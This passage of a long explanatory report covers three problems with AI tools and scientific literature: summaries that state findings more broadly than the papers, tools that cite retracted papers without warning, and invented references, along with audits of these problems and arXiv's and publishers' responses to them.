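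Other examples are harder to defend. One abstract concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. It gave the weekly doses, the 26-week duration and the patients' other treatments, and reported that the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe it would need several of the details the summary left out.

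The purpose of a summary does not explain the broadening well either. The writers at *Journal Watch* also have to make research useful to busy doctors, and they did so without making significantly broader claims. If the models' broad wording were a reasonable response to what users want, asking for accuracy should have reduced it, but in most models this increased it.

Abstracts may also state results more strongly than the rest of the paper does. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to assess how strongly papers expressed their main results, and in some fields the results came across as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. A summary could match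 such an abstract exactly and still sound too certain, which is a particular risk when a search tool can read only the abstract.

Grawitch's objection therefore applies to many changes of tense, but not to summaries that leave out doses, populations or comparisons. The published rates include both kinds of change, so they measure how often models broadened a claim, but not how often they would mislead a doctor.

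### What reduces the error

The choice of model made the largest difference in Peters and Chin-Yee's test. With the same prompt and abstracts, results ranged from 19% for Claude 2 to 89% for LLaMA 3.3. Newer versions often did worse than older ones from the same company, so a good result for one version may not hold for the next. They propose that developers use the study's coding method as a benchmark for each new model.

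The results also depended on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Many chatbot websites don't let users change this setting, so lowering it mainly helps people who use the model through a programming interface.

The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall, and the accuracy prompt usually backfired. Naming a specific fault may work better. ChatGPT stopped overusing words such as "groundbreaking" when the press team's prompts addressed them, according to Briefly's *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers*. But when Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues varied how specific their prompts were, or had the models correct their own work, human-written summaries still scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness.

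Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers make models report results in the past tense, but they did not test this. Studies of readers give little reason to expect it to help much. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) found that readers thought findings in past-tense headlines applied just as widely as those in generic ones. Adding "some" narrowed their interpretation slightly. Peters and colleagues likewise found that laypeople read past-tense conclusions more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. A past-tense rule would improve a model's score on the benchmark but might not change what the public believes.

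It may be better to require every summary to include details such as who took part, how many there were, what they received, for how long and compared with what. The evidence for this is indirect. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models answered set questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro introduced no distortions in 75 answers, but they did omit information that the experts had given. Claims are often too broad because they leave out a detail. A form with a separate field for each detail would be safer than a paragraph, because a reader can see an empty field. A template alone is not enough, since ChatGPT did not meet the press team's standards even with the team's own template.

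If a summary linked each claim to the passage behind it, a reader could see that "the drug normalises blood pressure" in the invented trial was based on 38% against 24%. Nobody seems to have tested whether such links reduce overgeneralisation, or how often readers would follow them. They should help most with missing numbers and populations, which the linked passage is likely to contain. They would help less with a correlation presented as a cause, because the reader also has to know how the researchers designed the study. Eisenstadt said she would have had to read the entire study and go to the methods to catch the problem with the schizophrenia headline.

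## Retracted papers in AI answers

An AI summary can be faithful to a paper and still mislead, because the journal may have since retracted the paper. The retraction of the apple cider vinegar trial changed its status but not the weight loss it reported. Someone who reads about the trial in a chatbot's answer will learn of the retraction only if the answer mentions it. A paper's retraction status is public and usually free to look up, but it often doesn't reach the answer.

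### The route of a retraction notice

A retraction begins with a notice, which many journals publish as a short separate article. Like the paper it retracts, the notice usually has a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that identifies one publication. The publisher should then register the retraction with Crossref, a non-profit organisation that keeps the DOI records of most journals. The notice's record has a field for the DOI of the retracted paper, so software can link the two.

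Many publishers skip this step or do it inconsistently. Crossref's data were "markedly incomplete" beside the Retraction Watch database, according to the journal Science Editor. That database held 43,000 retractions in September 2023. Retraction Watch is a news site whose staff search publishers' websites and scholarly databases for retractions and update their list every working day. Crossref bought the database that month and made it public, according to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* page. Crossref has since added the entries, which staff check by hand, to the data it supplies to other software.

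In biomedicine, the National Library of Medicine (NLM) links the retraction notice to the paper in PubMed and labels the paper a "Retracted Publication". NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed* requires the notice to appear in citable form and make clear that the whole article is withdrawn. If a journal retracts a single table, NLM treats the notice as an erratum and does not label the paper as retracted.

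Research catalogues then copy these records, and AI literature tools often copy from the catalogues. Each step can introduce mistakes. OpenAlex, a free catalogue, had wrongly marked about 2,300 works as retracted when they had received only corrections or expressions of concern, which are editors' warnings that a paper may be unreliable. Portenoy (2024) announced the fix in *Retractions data update*.

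An AI tool can miss a retraction notice in several ways. A language model without retrieval has only its training text, which may be older than the retraction. A tool with retrieval may have indexed the paper before the retraction and never updated the record, or it may hold an old copy of the paper. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a test with a breast cancer paper that its journal retracted on 12 May 2025. PubMed and the publisher displayed clear warnings. SciSpace, a research tool, supplied an earlier PDF without a warning. When the librarians asked its chat function about a retraction, it replied that the paper did not discuss this.

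An AI tool may not tell the reader that a paper has been retracted, even when its index labels the paper correctly. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay found that two tools, scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant, could retrieve a record marked as retracted and summarise the paper without mentioning the retraction.

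### Nine free tools and fifteen papers

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited, and the five most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025. One was Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on bowel disease and developmental disorders in children, which started the scare about the MMR vaccine and autism.

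The researchers asked each tool five questions about each paper, and asked every question twice. They requested an overview of publications on the paper's keywords, relevant articles on the same topic, and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it was retracted and why. An answer that presented the paper without a clear warning counted as wrong, and words such as "controversial" or "heavily criticized" did not count as a warning.

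| Tool | All five answers right (of 15 papers) | Retracted paper in topic overview without warning (of 15) | Rating changed when asked again (of 75 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
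| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

With so few papers, the ranking of the general chatbots means little. A score of eight out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 75%. The gap between the general chatbots and the three research-focused tools is harder to explain by chance, since the chatbots got 36 complete sets right out of 90 and the research tools none out of 45. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools rely on static databases that their makers do not regularly synchronise with PubMed. The questions may also have contributed, because a tool that answers only from the text of papers cannot look up whether a journal has retracted one.

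The overview results are harder to interpret, because a tool passed if it left the paper out for any reason. Copilot's low figure of two could mean that it screened out retracted papers or that it did not find them. The researchers later added a control group of unretracted papers, and the tools found the right paper in up to 90% of cases. But they ran this check on newer versions of the tools, so it can't explain Copilot's low figure in the summer of 2025.

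ChatGPT 4 also wrote the keywords for the searches, which Labenbacher and colleagues warn may have favoured ChatGPT. However, tools lost no marks for failing to find a retracted paper, so well-chosen keywords could equally have lowered its score. Thirteen of the 15 papers were medical. Paid versions of the tools might have done better.

### What models know about retractions

A model that answers without searching can take a retraction into account only if it learned of the retraction in training and connects it with the paper. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested this with 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention in the news and online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or serious public criticism.

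The researchers gave ChatGPT 4o-mini each title and abstract 30 times in September 2024 and asked it to rate the paper's quality on the UK's scale for assessing university research. They did not ask about retractions because, Thelwall told Khedkar in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, "that's not what a user would do". None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average rating fell between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

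They then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. Some of these answers may be correct, because other studies may still support a claim after one paper is retracted. But ChatGPT also affirmed at least one plainly false claim, that *Acinonyx kurteni* was the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of it is a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. The model was more careful about some prominent health claims, including three about COVID-19.

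Old training data explains very little of this. The model's training text ended in October 2023, and all but eight of the 217 papers had already received serious public criticism by then.

To test whether models can identify retractions that they fail to mention, Thelwall (2026) asked three models directly about 161 of the retracted papers in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* The models, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1, ran without web access. Journals had retracted all 161 papers at least nine months before the models' training text ended. GPT OSS identified 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 16% and DeepSeek 12%. All three identified the same 14 papers, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, so they had evidently learned something about a few well-known cases. But the reasons they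 gave were often wrong, even when detailed.

In that study, models given the full text of ordinary papers wrongly reported a retraction in only about one answer in 900. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots that produced far more false alarms. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave the chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which ones were retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the researcher with the most retractions on record, 50 were his unretracted papers, and 32 were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, but only about 4.5% of those by the other J. Boldts.

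That difference suggests the chatbots were partly guessing from Boldt's reputation. It may also explain why Thelwall's models, which were given ordinary papers without their authors' names, raised so few false alarms. When Metze's team repeated the test on seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers were now hedges such as "worth double-checking". An author who wants to clean up a reference list would still have to check each paper.

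A low count of retracted papers can be a bad sign, because a chatbot may be making up references instead. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o used a retracted paper in 74 answers and noted the retraction in nearly two-thirds of those. Grok 3 used a retracted paper in 69 answers and noted the retraction in fewer than half. DeepSeek-v3 used only one, largely because it made up references in 82 of its answers. The test was fairly easy, since every paper had "retracted" or "retraction" in its PubMed title.

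These results mostly concern models from 2024 and 2025. Thelwall's test is the most recent, but its models work offline, so it does not show how the search tools of late 2026 perform. No comparable test of those tools seems to have appeared.

### Looking up the status

An AI tool can check for retractions by comparing the DOI of each paper it retrieves with the Retraction Watch list. If there is a match, the tool can drop the paper or add the retraction notice to the model's input. Better models might recognise more retractions, but this check does not require a better model because it matches DOIs exactly and involves no judgement about the science.

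Labenbacher and colleagues write that developers cannot remove retracted findings from a trained model, so they recommend checking its output against Crossref or PubMed. Such a check also picks up new retractions without retraining the model.

Thelwall and colleagues accidentally submitted a retraction notice instead of the abstract for two papers in their study. ChatGPT gave these papers average ratings of 1.01 and 1.13, while most of the others scored above 3, which suggests that a model can use a notice when it is given one. But putting the notice in the input isn't always enough. Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages and asked OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a summary, and neither mentioned the retraction. He therefore recommends that ordinary code, rather than the language model, mark the citation as retracted.

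MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) provides the best evidence that a retraction lookup helps. In June 2025 its journalists asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2's ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and in August it cited five. Other changes to the tool could have contributed, but a routine update is unlikely to cause so large a fall. Labenbacher and colleagues tested the July version, which may not have had the retraction data.

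By 2025, several tools had some check for retracted papers. Elicit removed papers that OpenAlex marked as retracted, and Tay reports that Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant excluded retracted papers. Ai2 told MIT Technology Review that its tool did not automatically detect or remove them. It could still pick up a retraction from other papers that discussed it. In Tay's tests, it described the retraction of a famous paper on mentoring in science but summarised a little-known retracted paper without any warning, though a DOI lookup should catch both.

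Developers also have to decide whether to hide retracted papers or label them. Hiding them suits someone gathering evidence for a treatment, and Tay recommends it as the default. But someone who asks a chatbot about the vinegar trial after reading about it in a newspaper needs to know that it was retracted. Labels can also give the reason for a retraction. For example, a journal may retract a paper because it duplicates another, which does not make the findings false.

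### What a lookup misses

A lookup can find a retraction only if it is on the list under an identifier that the tool has. Ivan Oransky, the co-founder of Retraction Watch, does not describe its database as comprehensive, and some entries have no DOI. A preprint of a retracted paper may have its own DOI, which will not match. If a user uploads a PDF, the tool first has to extract the DOI. Lists can also mark papers as retracted by mistake. While OpenAlex's 2,300 mistaken labels were in place, any tool that removed every paper marked as retracted would have hidden those works, and its users would have had no reason to suspect it.

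A clean result also doesn't mean that a paper is sound. Even a perfect lookup would have passed the vinegar trial until its retraction. Expressions of concern would sometimes give an earlier warning, but the Retraction Watch database covers them less fully than retractions. AI tools that look for unreported errors might catch some of the remaining flawed papers, but this requires scientific judgement, which a lookup does not.

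Systematic reviews are a larger gap in retraction checks. Xu and colleagues found 847 reviews that had pooled retracted trials. Each review has its own DOI, so a retraction lookup won't flag it unless its journal has retracted it too. A chatbot could therefore exclude a retracted trial but repeat its result from a review, with a citation that looks stronger than one to the trial itself.

A tool could also check every reference in a review against the list of retracted papers. This would catch many of the affected reviews, but it would flag reviews that cite a retracted trial only to exclude it or discuss the retraction. The Cochrane review of Mediterranean diets handled a retraction properly, yet a crude check of its references could still mark it as suspect. Someone has to find out which trials went into the meta-analysis to tell such a review from one that pooled the faulty data. If a retracted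 trial was included, they have to recalculate the result without it.

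## Invented references and who is held responsible for them

An invented reference is a citation to a work that does not exist, and it usually comes from a language model. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references that models supplied did not exist. These figures don't show how many invented references are published, because authors can check a model's references before submitting a paper.

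### Counting works that do not exist

Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. Most of the papers were preprints, manuscripts that authors post online without waiting for peer review. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The rest were a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical papers.

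The team's software took the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found a match for 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were non-academic sources, such as news articles, or had titles that the software had misread. After GPT-4o-mini removed the non-academic references and the researchers extracted the titles again, 1.54% still had no match. The researchers looked these up in Google Scholar and accepted a reference as real if it had a clearly matching record there or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

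A reference that none of these searches can match may still be to a real but obscure work. Unmatched references appeared at a fairly steady rate before ChatGPT, so Zhao and colleagues used the rate up to late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 references had no match in 2021 and 14 in every 1,000 had none in 2025, the researchers would estimate that four in every 1,000 were invented in 2025, but they wouldn't know which four of the 14.

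| Collection | Papers examined | Share of references invented, August 2025 | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers reached the audit's best-known figure, 146,932 invented references in 2025, by assuming that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. Nearly two-thirds of August's total comes from PubMed Central. The researchers must have scaled up PubMed Central's share from their sample, which contains only about 280,000 references a month. An error in PubMed Central's rate would therefore affect the total far more than an error in SSRN's, even though SSRN's rate is seven times as high.

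Zhao and colleagues think the true number is higher, because they looked only for titles that don't exist. They would usually miss a real title with an invented co-author, or a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain. Their use of Google Scholar also causes an undercount. If several authors have copied the same invented reference, the audit counts it as real, so it probably misses the most widely copied ones.

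The rate of unmatched references rose after 2022 in all four collections, and on arXiv it was higher in subfields and papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. This suggests that AI contributed, though other changes, such as a habit of citing more obscure sources, could also have raised the rate. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this was when AI search and research assistants began to supply citations automatically. If so, tools with retrieval have not solved the problem of invented references.

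### The second audit and why its count is lower

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published another audit, of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers containing an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

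CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports 4,046 invented references among the 97.1 million that Topaz's team could verify, or about one in 24,000. (Retraction Watch gives 4,406, probably because two digits were swapped.) Zhao and colleagues estimated a much higher rate, one in 370, for PubMed Central in August 2025. Topaz's figure includes 2023, when invented references were rare, but this can explain only a small part of the gap.

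The audits also counted different things. Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess, whereas Topaz's team used AI to identify individual references as fabricated. The papers Topaz's team audited contained 126 million references, of which nearly 29 million went unchecked. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article says that these lacked a working identifier such as a DOI, and the most blatant inventions are likely to be among them. The same reader says they found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching reference lists for the names "Doe J" and "Smith J" together. One article, from a materials science journal outside the Lancet audit, had at least nine references that the reader judged to be invented, with DOIs that did not work.

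Some of the references that Topaz's team flagged may be real. Three reviewers checked 500 of them by hand and confirmed that about seven in ten were fake, according to The Slop News' *97 million citations scanned fake references surged 12 fold*. If that rate holds for all 4,046, about 1,200 are false alarms. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods. Even so, the 29 million unchecked references could easily contain more fakes than there are false alarms, so the Lancet count is best read as a minimum.

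A smaller analysis by *Nature* and a British company, Grounded AI, supports a higher figure. The Slop News' *tens of thousands of scientific papers now cite sources that dont exist* reports that they examined more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers and confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of them, or about 1.6%. That is seven times Topaz's rate for 2025. If other publishers' papers have a similar rate, more than 110,000 of that year's roughly seven million publications are affected.

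So estimates of the number of affected papers differ several-fold. But both large audits found the sharpest rise in mid-2024, and neither found any sign of it levelling off.

### Where they cluster and whom they credit

Most papers with invented references contain only a few. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. In Topaz's data, 91% of the 2,810 papers with invented references had only one or two, though one paper had 18 in a list of 30. An editor would probably notice a paper like that, but one false entry in a list of 40 is hard to tell from the rest.

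Social science and computer science papers had the highest rates in Zhao and colleagues' audit. Among PubMed Central journals, rates differed clearly by prestige only at the extremes. The top tenth had lower rates and the bottom tenth had higher ones, while rates for the rest varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent pattern. Topaz found that one publisher had more than 14 times the rate of the most selective journals, and that review articles had a 57% higher rate than other papers.

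Papers with invented references tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers, and 32.1% had published none. The gap was much smaller in PubMed Central, at 27.4%. By 2025 these authors were publishing about as much as their peers, which Zhao and colleagues link to AI making papers easier to produce. Some would have caught up anyway, because someone just starting out in 2022 had three more years to get established.

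Invented references often name people who don't exist. When they name real researchers, those researchers tend to be already successful. They had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers credited in real citations from the same field and month, and slightly more of them had male names. The real references in papers containing invented ones also leaned towards prominent authors. This fits with models' tendency to choose well-known work when they cite real papers. That tendency probably matters more for careers, because real citations vastly outnumber invented ones.

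### How an invented reference spreads

Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. He did not recognise the reference, which was invented. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the reference listed a journal in which he had never published (Naddaf and Quill, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*).

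Google Scholar's alert shows that the search engine had indexed the dental paper's reference list and linked the entry to Cabanac, so the false reference had already spread beyond the paper. Cabanac could tell that it was false because he knows what he has written, but a dentist who checked it would have found a real researcher, a similar title and possibly an entry in a search engine.

Google Scholar can list a work based only on other papers' references to it. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing share of unmatched references in all four collections already had such entries. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science, a research data company, warns that these entries can let an invented reference pass a superficial check.

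Once a published paper cites an invented reference, other papers can spread it by copying. Suppose a chatbot makes up a 2021 trial in which vinegar reduced waist size, and an author cites it in an otherwise sound paper. A second author who needs a source for the same claim finds the sentence in the first paper and copies the reference without looking for the trial. An AI literature tool might then retrieve either passage and report that vinegar reduces waist size. Because the paper it cites is real, a check of that citation would find nothing wrong. Developers also train models on open-access papers, so a later model could learn about the trial from several sources that appear to support it.

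The audit measured how often invented references reach Google Scholar, but not how often authors copy them or models learn them. Both are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often they happen.

Opening the DOI to see whether it leads to the paper described is a better check than searching for the title. Comparing several models' answers before a reference is published can also help. In Naser's audit of ten models, requiring at least three to agree on a reference raised the share that were real from 16.5% to 95.6%. But models are most likely to agree on famous papers, so this test would reject many real but obscure ones. It would also become less reliable if future models all learned the same invented references from the literature.

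### What moderators and journals catch

Volunteer moderators check submissions to arXiv before they appear but don't peer-review them. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, invented references were 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted papers, so moderation does remove some of the worst manuscripts. But accepted papers contained an estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, co-wrote the audit, which makes this unflattering figure more credible.

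Journals did little better. The researchers found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This may be somewhat unfair to journals, because preprints they rejected for false references would have no published version to trace. But authors may have removed some of the other 14.7% to shorten the list, without anyone noticing they were false.

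A Springer Nature journal published an article on bowel surgery in which 12 of the 14 references were invented. Waite, a hospital librarian in Sheffield, discovered them after publication, according to Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026). She said she could see how one or two might slip through, but not so many. Retraction Watch later received two further versions of the reference list. The first contained more nonexistent sources, and the second contained real ones.

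### arXiv's new rules

arXiv has tightened its rules several times since late 2025. On 31 October that year it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them following peer review. A position paper argues for a view, such as how a field should develop. Moderators had seen too many of both kinds that appeared to be the work of language models, but arXiv published no figures to support this.

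Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, tested that reasoning. They used a language model to sort computer science papers into reviews (including position papers) and other research, and a commercial detector, Pangram, to judge from the title and abstract whether AI had written them. For 2025, the detector flagged 43.3% of the reviews and 23.3% of the other papers, so arXiv was right that reviews were more often AI-written. But there were far fewer reviews than other papers, and Elazar and Antoniak estimate that AI wrote 4,783 reviews and 26,801 other papers.

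An AI-written abstract does not prove that AI wrote the rest of the paper. When Elazar and Antoniak ran the detector on the full text of 430 flagged papers, it flagged only 57.9% of them again. Applying the separate rates for reviews and other papers would reduce the estimates to about 2,400 reviews and 15,900 other papers. This would make the imbalance slightly larger, so the objection still holds.

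The rule also affects some subjects much more than others. Reviews and position papers make up 49.2% of the papers in the Computers and Society category but 2.4% in computer vision. Elazar and Antoniak point out that research on education and AI safety often takes these forms, so a rule meant to stop mass-produced surveys also keeps out a good deal of serious scholarship until a journal or conference accepts it.

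arXiv's choice has some merit. Reviews are under a tenth of computer science papers, but restricting them removes about 15% of the flagged ones. Topaz also found that reviews have more invented references, which is an independent reason to single them out, although that finding comes from biomedicine. arXiv did not give Elazar and Antoniak data on rejected submissions, so they could study only posted papers and can't say how much of the moderators' time reviews were taking up.

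In January 2026 arXiv began to require first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author in their field, to curb fraudulent submissions, according to Library Learning Space (2026). In May Thomas Dietterich, who chaired the computer science section, announced that authors would face a one-year ban if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output. His examples in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* include invented references and a leftover instruction to replace illustrative data with real numbers. After the ban, arXiv will post an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

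arXiv can penalise authors for a single offence. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a moderator must flag the paper and a section chair must confirm the evidence, and that authors can appeal. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that the site also uses an algorithm to identify suspect papers and accepts complaints from readers. The rule allows authors to use a chatbot throughout if they report significant use and check the results.

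The headline in *Times Higher Education* calls the ban welcome but unenforceable. The magazine also reports that Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, supports the ban's aim but doubts that punishment can work on this scale. If 3.6% of arXiv's 40,363 submissions in September 2026 contained an invented reference, matching the audit's earlier rise in lightly affected papers, moderators and section chairs would have nearly 1,500 cases to decide from that month. They will catch only some, and an author's chance of a ban will depend partly on whether a reader complains.

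Another weakness of the requirement that follows the ban is that it relies on journals and conferences to vet the author's later work, yet most invented references in the bioRxiv preprints remained in the published journal versions. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* notes that even NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted papers with invented references in 2025. Peer review may improve the research, but checking the references would test more directly whether the author has learned to check them.

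On 1 October 2026 arXiv capped new submissions at two per person per calendar month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv works out better practices and improves its moderation. September submissions had roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

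Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time (The Insider, 2026). A co-authored paper counts only against the person who uploads it. The astronomy and open-access blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the cap by having different co-authors submit. Ten colleagues could post 20 papers a month between them. That is legitimate for a large physics experiment, but a group producing papers with AI could do the same.

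Dietterich told The Insider's readers that arXiv chose a cap because a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. He may well be right about the workload, but most invented references are scattered one or two at a time among many papers. An author who posts one paper a year with one invented reference will never reach the cap. The cap should give moderators more time, but it will reduce invented references only if they spend some of that time checking reference lists.

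### What authors and journals owe

Under arXiv's rules, everyone who signs a paper is fully responsible for its contents, however they produced them, and nobody may list an AI tool as an author. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, make the same point in a commentary on the Lancet audit. They want journals to retract any paper with an invented reference, partly because this might make authors check more carefully.

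David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, disagrees. He told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how the reference supports the paper's results. Topaz also prefers a correction when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings, and thinks many are honest mistakes by people who failed to check an AI tool's output. About 2,560 of his 2,810 papers have only one or two invented references, and about 250 have more.

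Retracting every paper with an invented reference would hurt readers as well as authors. Retracting a sound clinical trial over one invented reference in its introduction could remove good data from later reviews, and an AI tool that excludes retracted papers would hide the trial. In a review article, however, the references are the evidence. One invented trial there may change the conclusion, so Resnik's test would justify a retraction even for a single reference. Applying the test requires an editor to work out how the paper uses each reference, which takes longer than applying a fixed rule.

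Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, says that misconduct includes an element of intent and that the author's institution has to decide whether an invented reference qualifies. Intent is hard to prove, since most people who cite a paper that doesn't exist probably believed the chatbot. arXiv's ban avoids this difficulty by penalising the failure to check, but it gives a careless beginner the same penalty as someone who mass-produces papers.

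In Zhao and colleagues' data, larger teams had lower rates of invented references than small teams and single authors. Extra readers may catch mistakes, or large teams may include more experienced people. Shared authorship can still leave references unchecked, because although arXiv holds each co-author responsible for the whole paper, each of 20 co-authors may assume that someone else checked them.

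In most cases, nothing happens to the authors. When Topaz's team checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers with invented references. Some of those papers were only weeks old, but many dated from 2023 to 2025. Occasionally someone does face consequences. A professor at the University of Hong Kong resigned as associate dean in December 2025 after a scandal over AI-generated references, according to a Hong Kong Free Press report that Zhao and colleagues cite.

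Referees are a weak safeguard against invented references, whatever a journal's rules for them, because they read mainly to judge the science. The publisher is better placed to check references, since it receives every manuscript and can run the same lookup on all of them. Topaz and his colleagues recommend doing this before peer review. They also want publishers to screen papers already in print, indexes to attach warnings that travel with a reference, and research integrity databases to record invented references as a separate category.

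Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends a manuscript back to its authors if some references look doubtful, and usually rejects it if more than a small proportion do. PLOS was still exploring options for screening all its journals. Returning the manuscript is a sensible first step, because a lookup will also flag some real references that cite obscure books or have mistyped titles. But a careless author may replace one invented reference with another, as in the bowel surgery article, so the publisher needs to check the new list too.

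A publisher that catches an invented reference before publication has one manuscript to deal with. Once the paper is out, the publisher has to issue a correction, index providers have to remove the false entry, and anyone who has copied it has to learn that it is false. This is a strong reason to make publishers as well as authors responsible for checking references, even if the mistake is entirely the author's.

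### Tool providers and professional users

The companies that make language models advise users to verify the output. The advice is reasonable, but it leaves the checking to someone who used the tool to save time and may not know the field well enough to notice an odd title. arXiv and the journals can do little to change this, because they can ban an author or reject a paper but have no such power over the company whose chatbot invented the reference.

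Providers could do more to prevent invented references. Naser found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for any, so the models invented references only when someone requested them. A provider could therefore have its chatbot search a catalogue whenever a user asks for references, and show only those it finds. This would remove most invented references, although it would sometimes leave out an obscure paper and would not stop the chatbot from misdescribing a real one. Naser also found that improvement depended on the provider, which suggests that the rate of invented references depends partly on how companies build their products.

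References have to be checked against a source outside the model, for much the same reason that retractions do. Asking the model to check its own references is a poor substitute. The Decoder reports that commercial models were poor at catching their own reference problems in tests with CiteAudit, an open-source tool for checking citations.

Professionals who use a chatbot to write documents are in the same position as authors. Zhao and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from April 2026 in which a leading law firm said that AI "hallucinations" had caused errors in a court filing. They also cite a report in the journal *Science* that US officials had played down false citations in a prominent government document on children's health. A lawyer or official who signs such a document can open each source first, and anyone relying on the document has good reason to expect that someone did.

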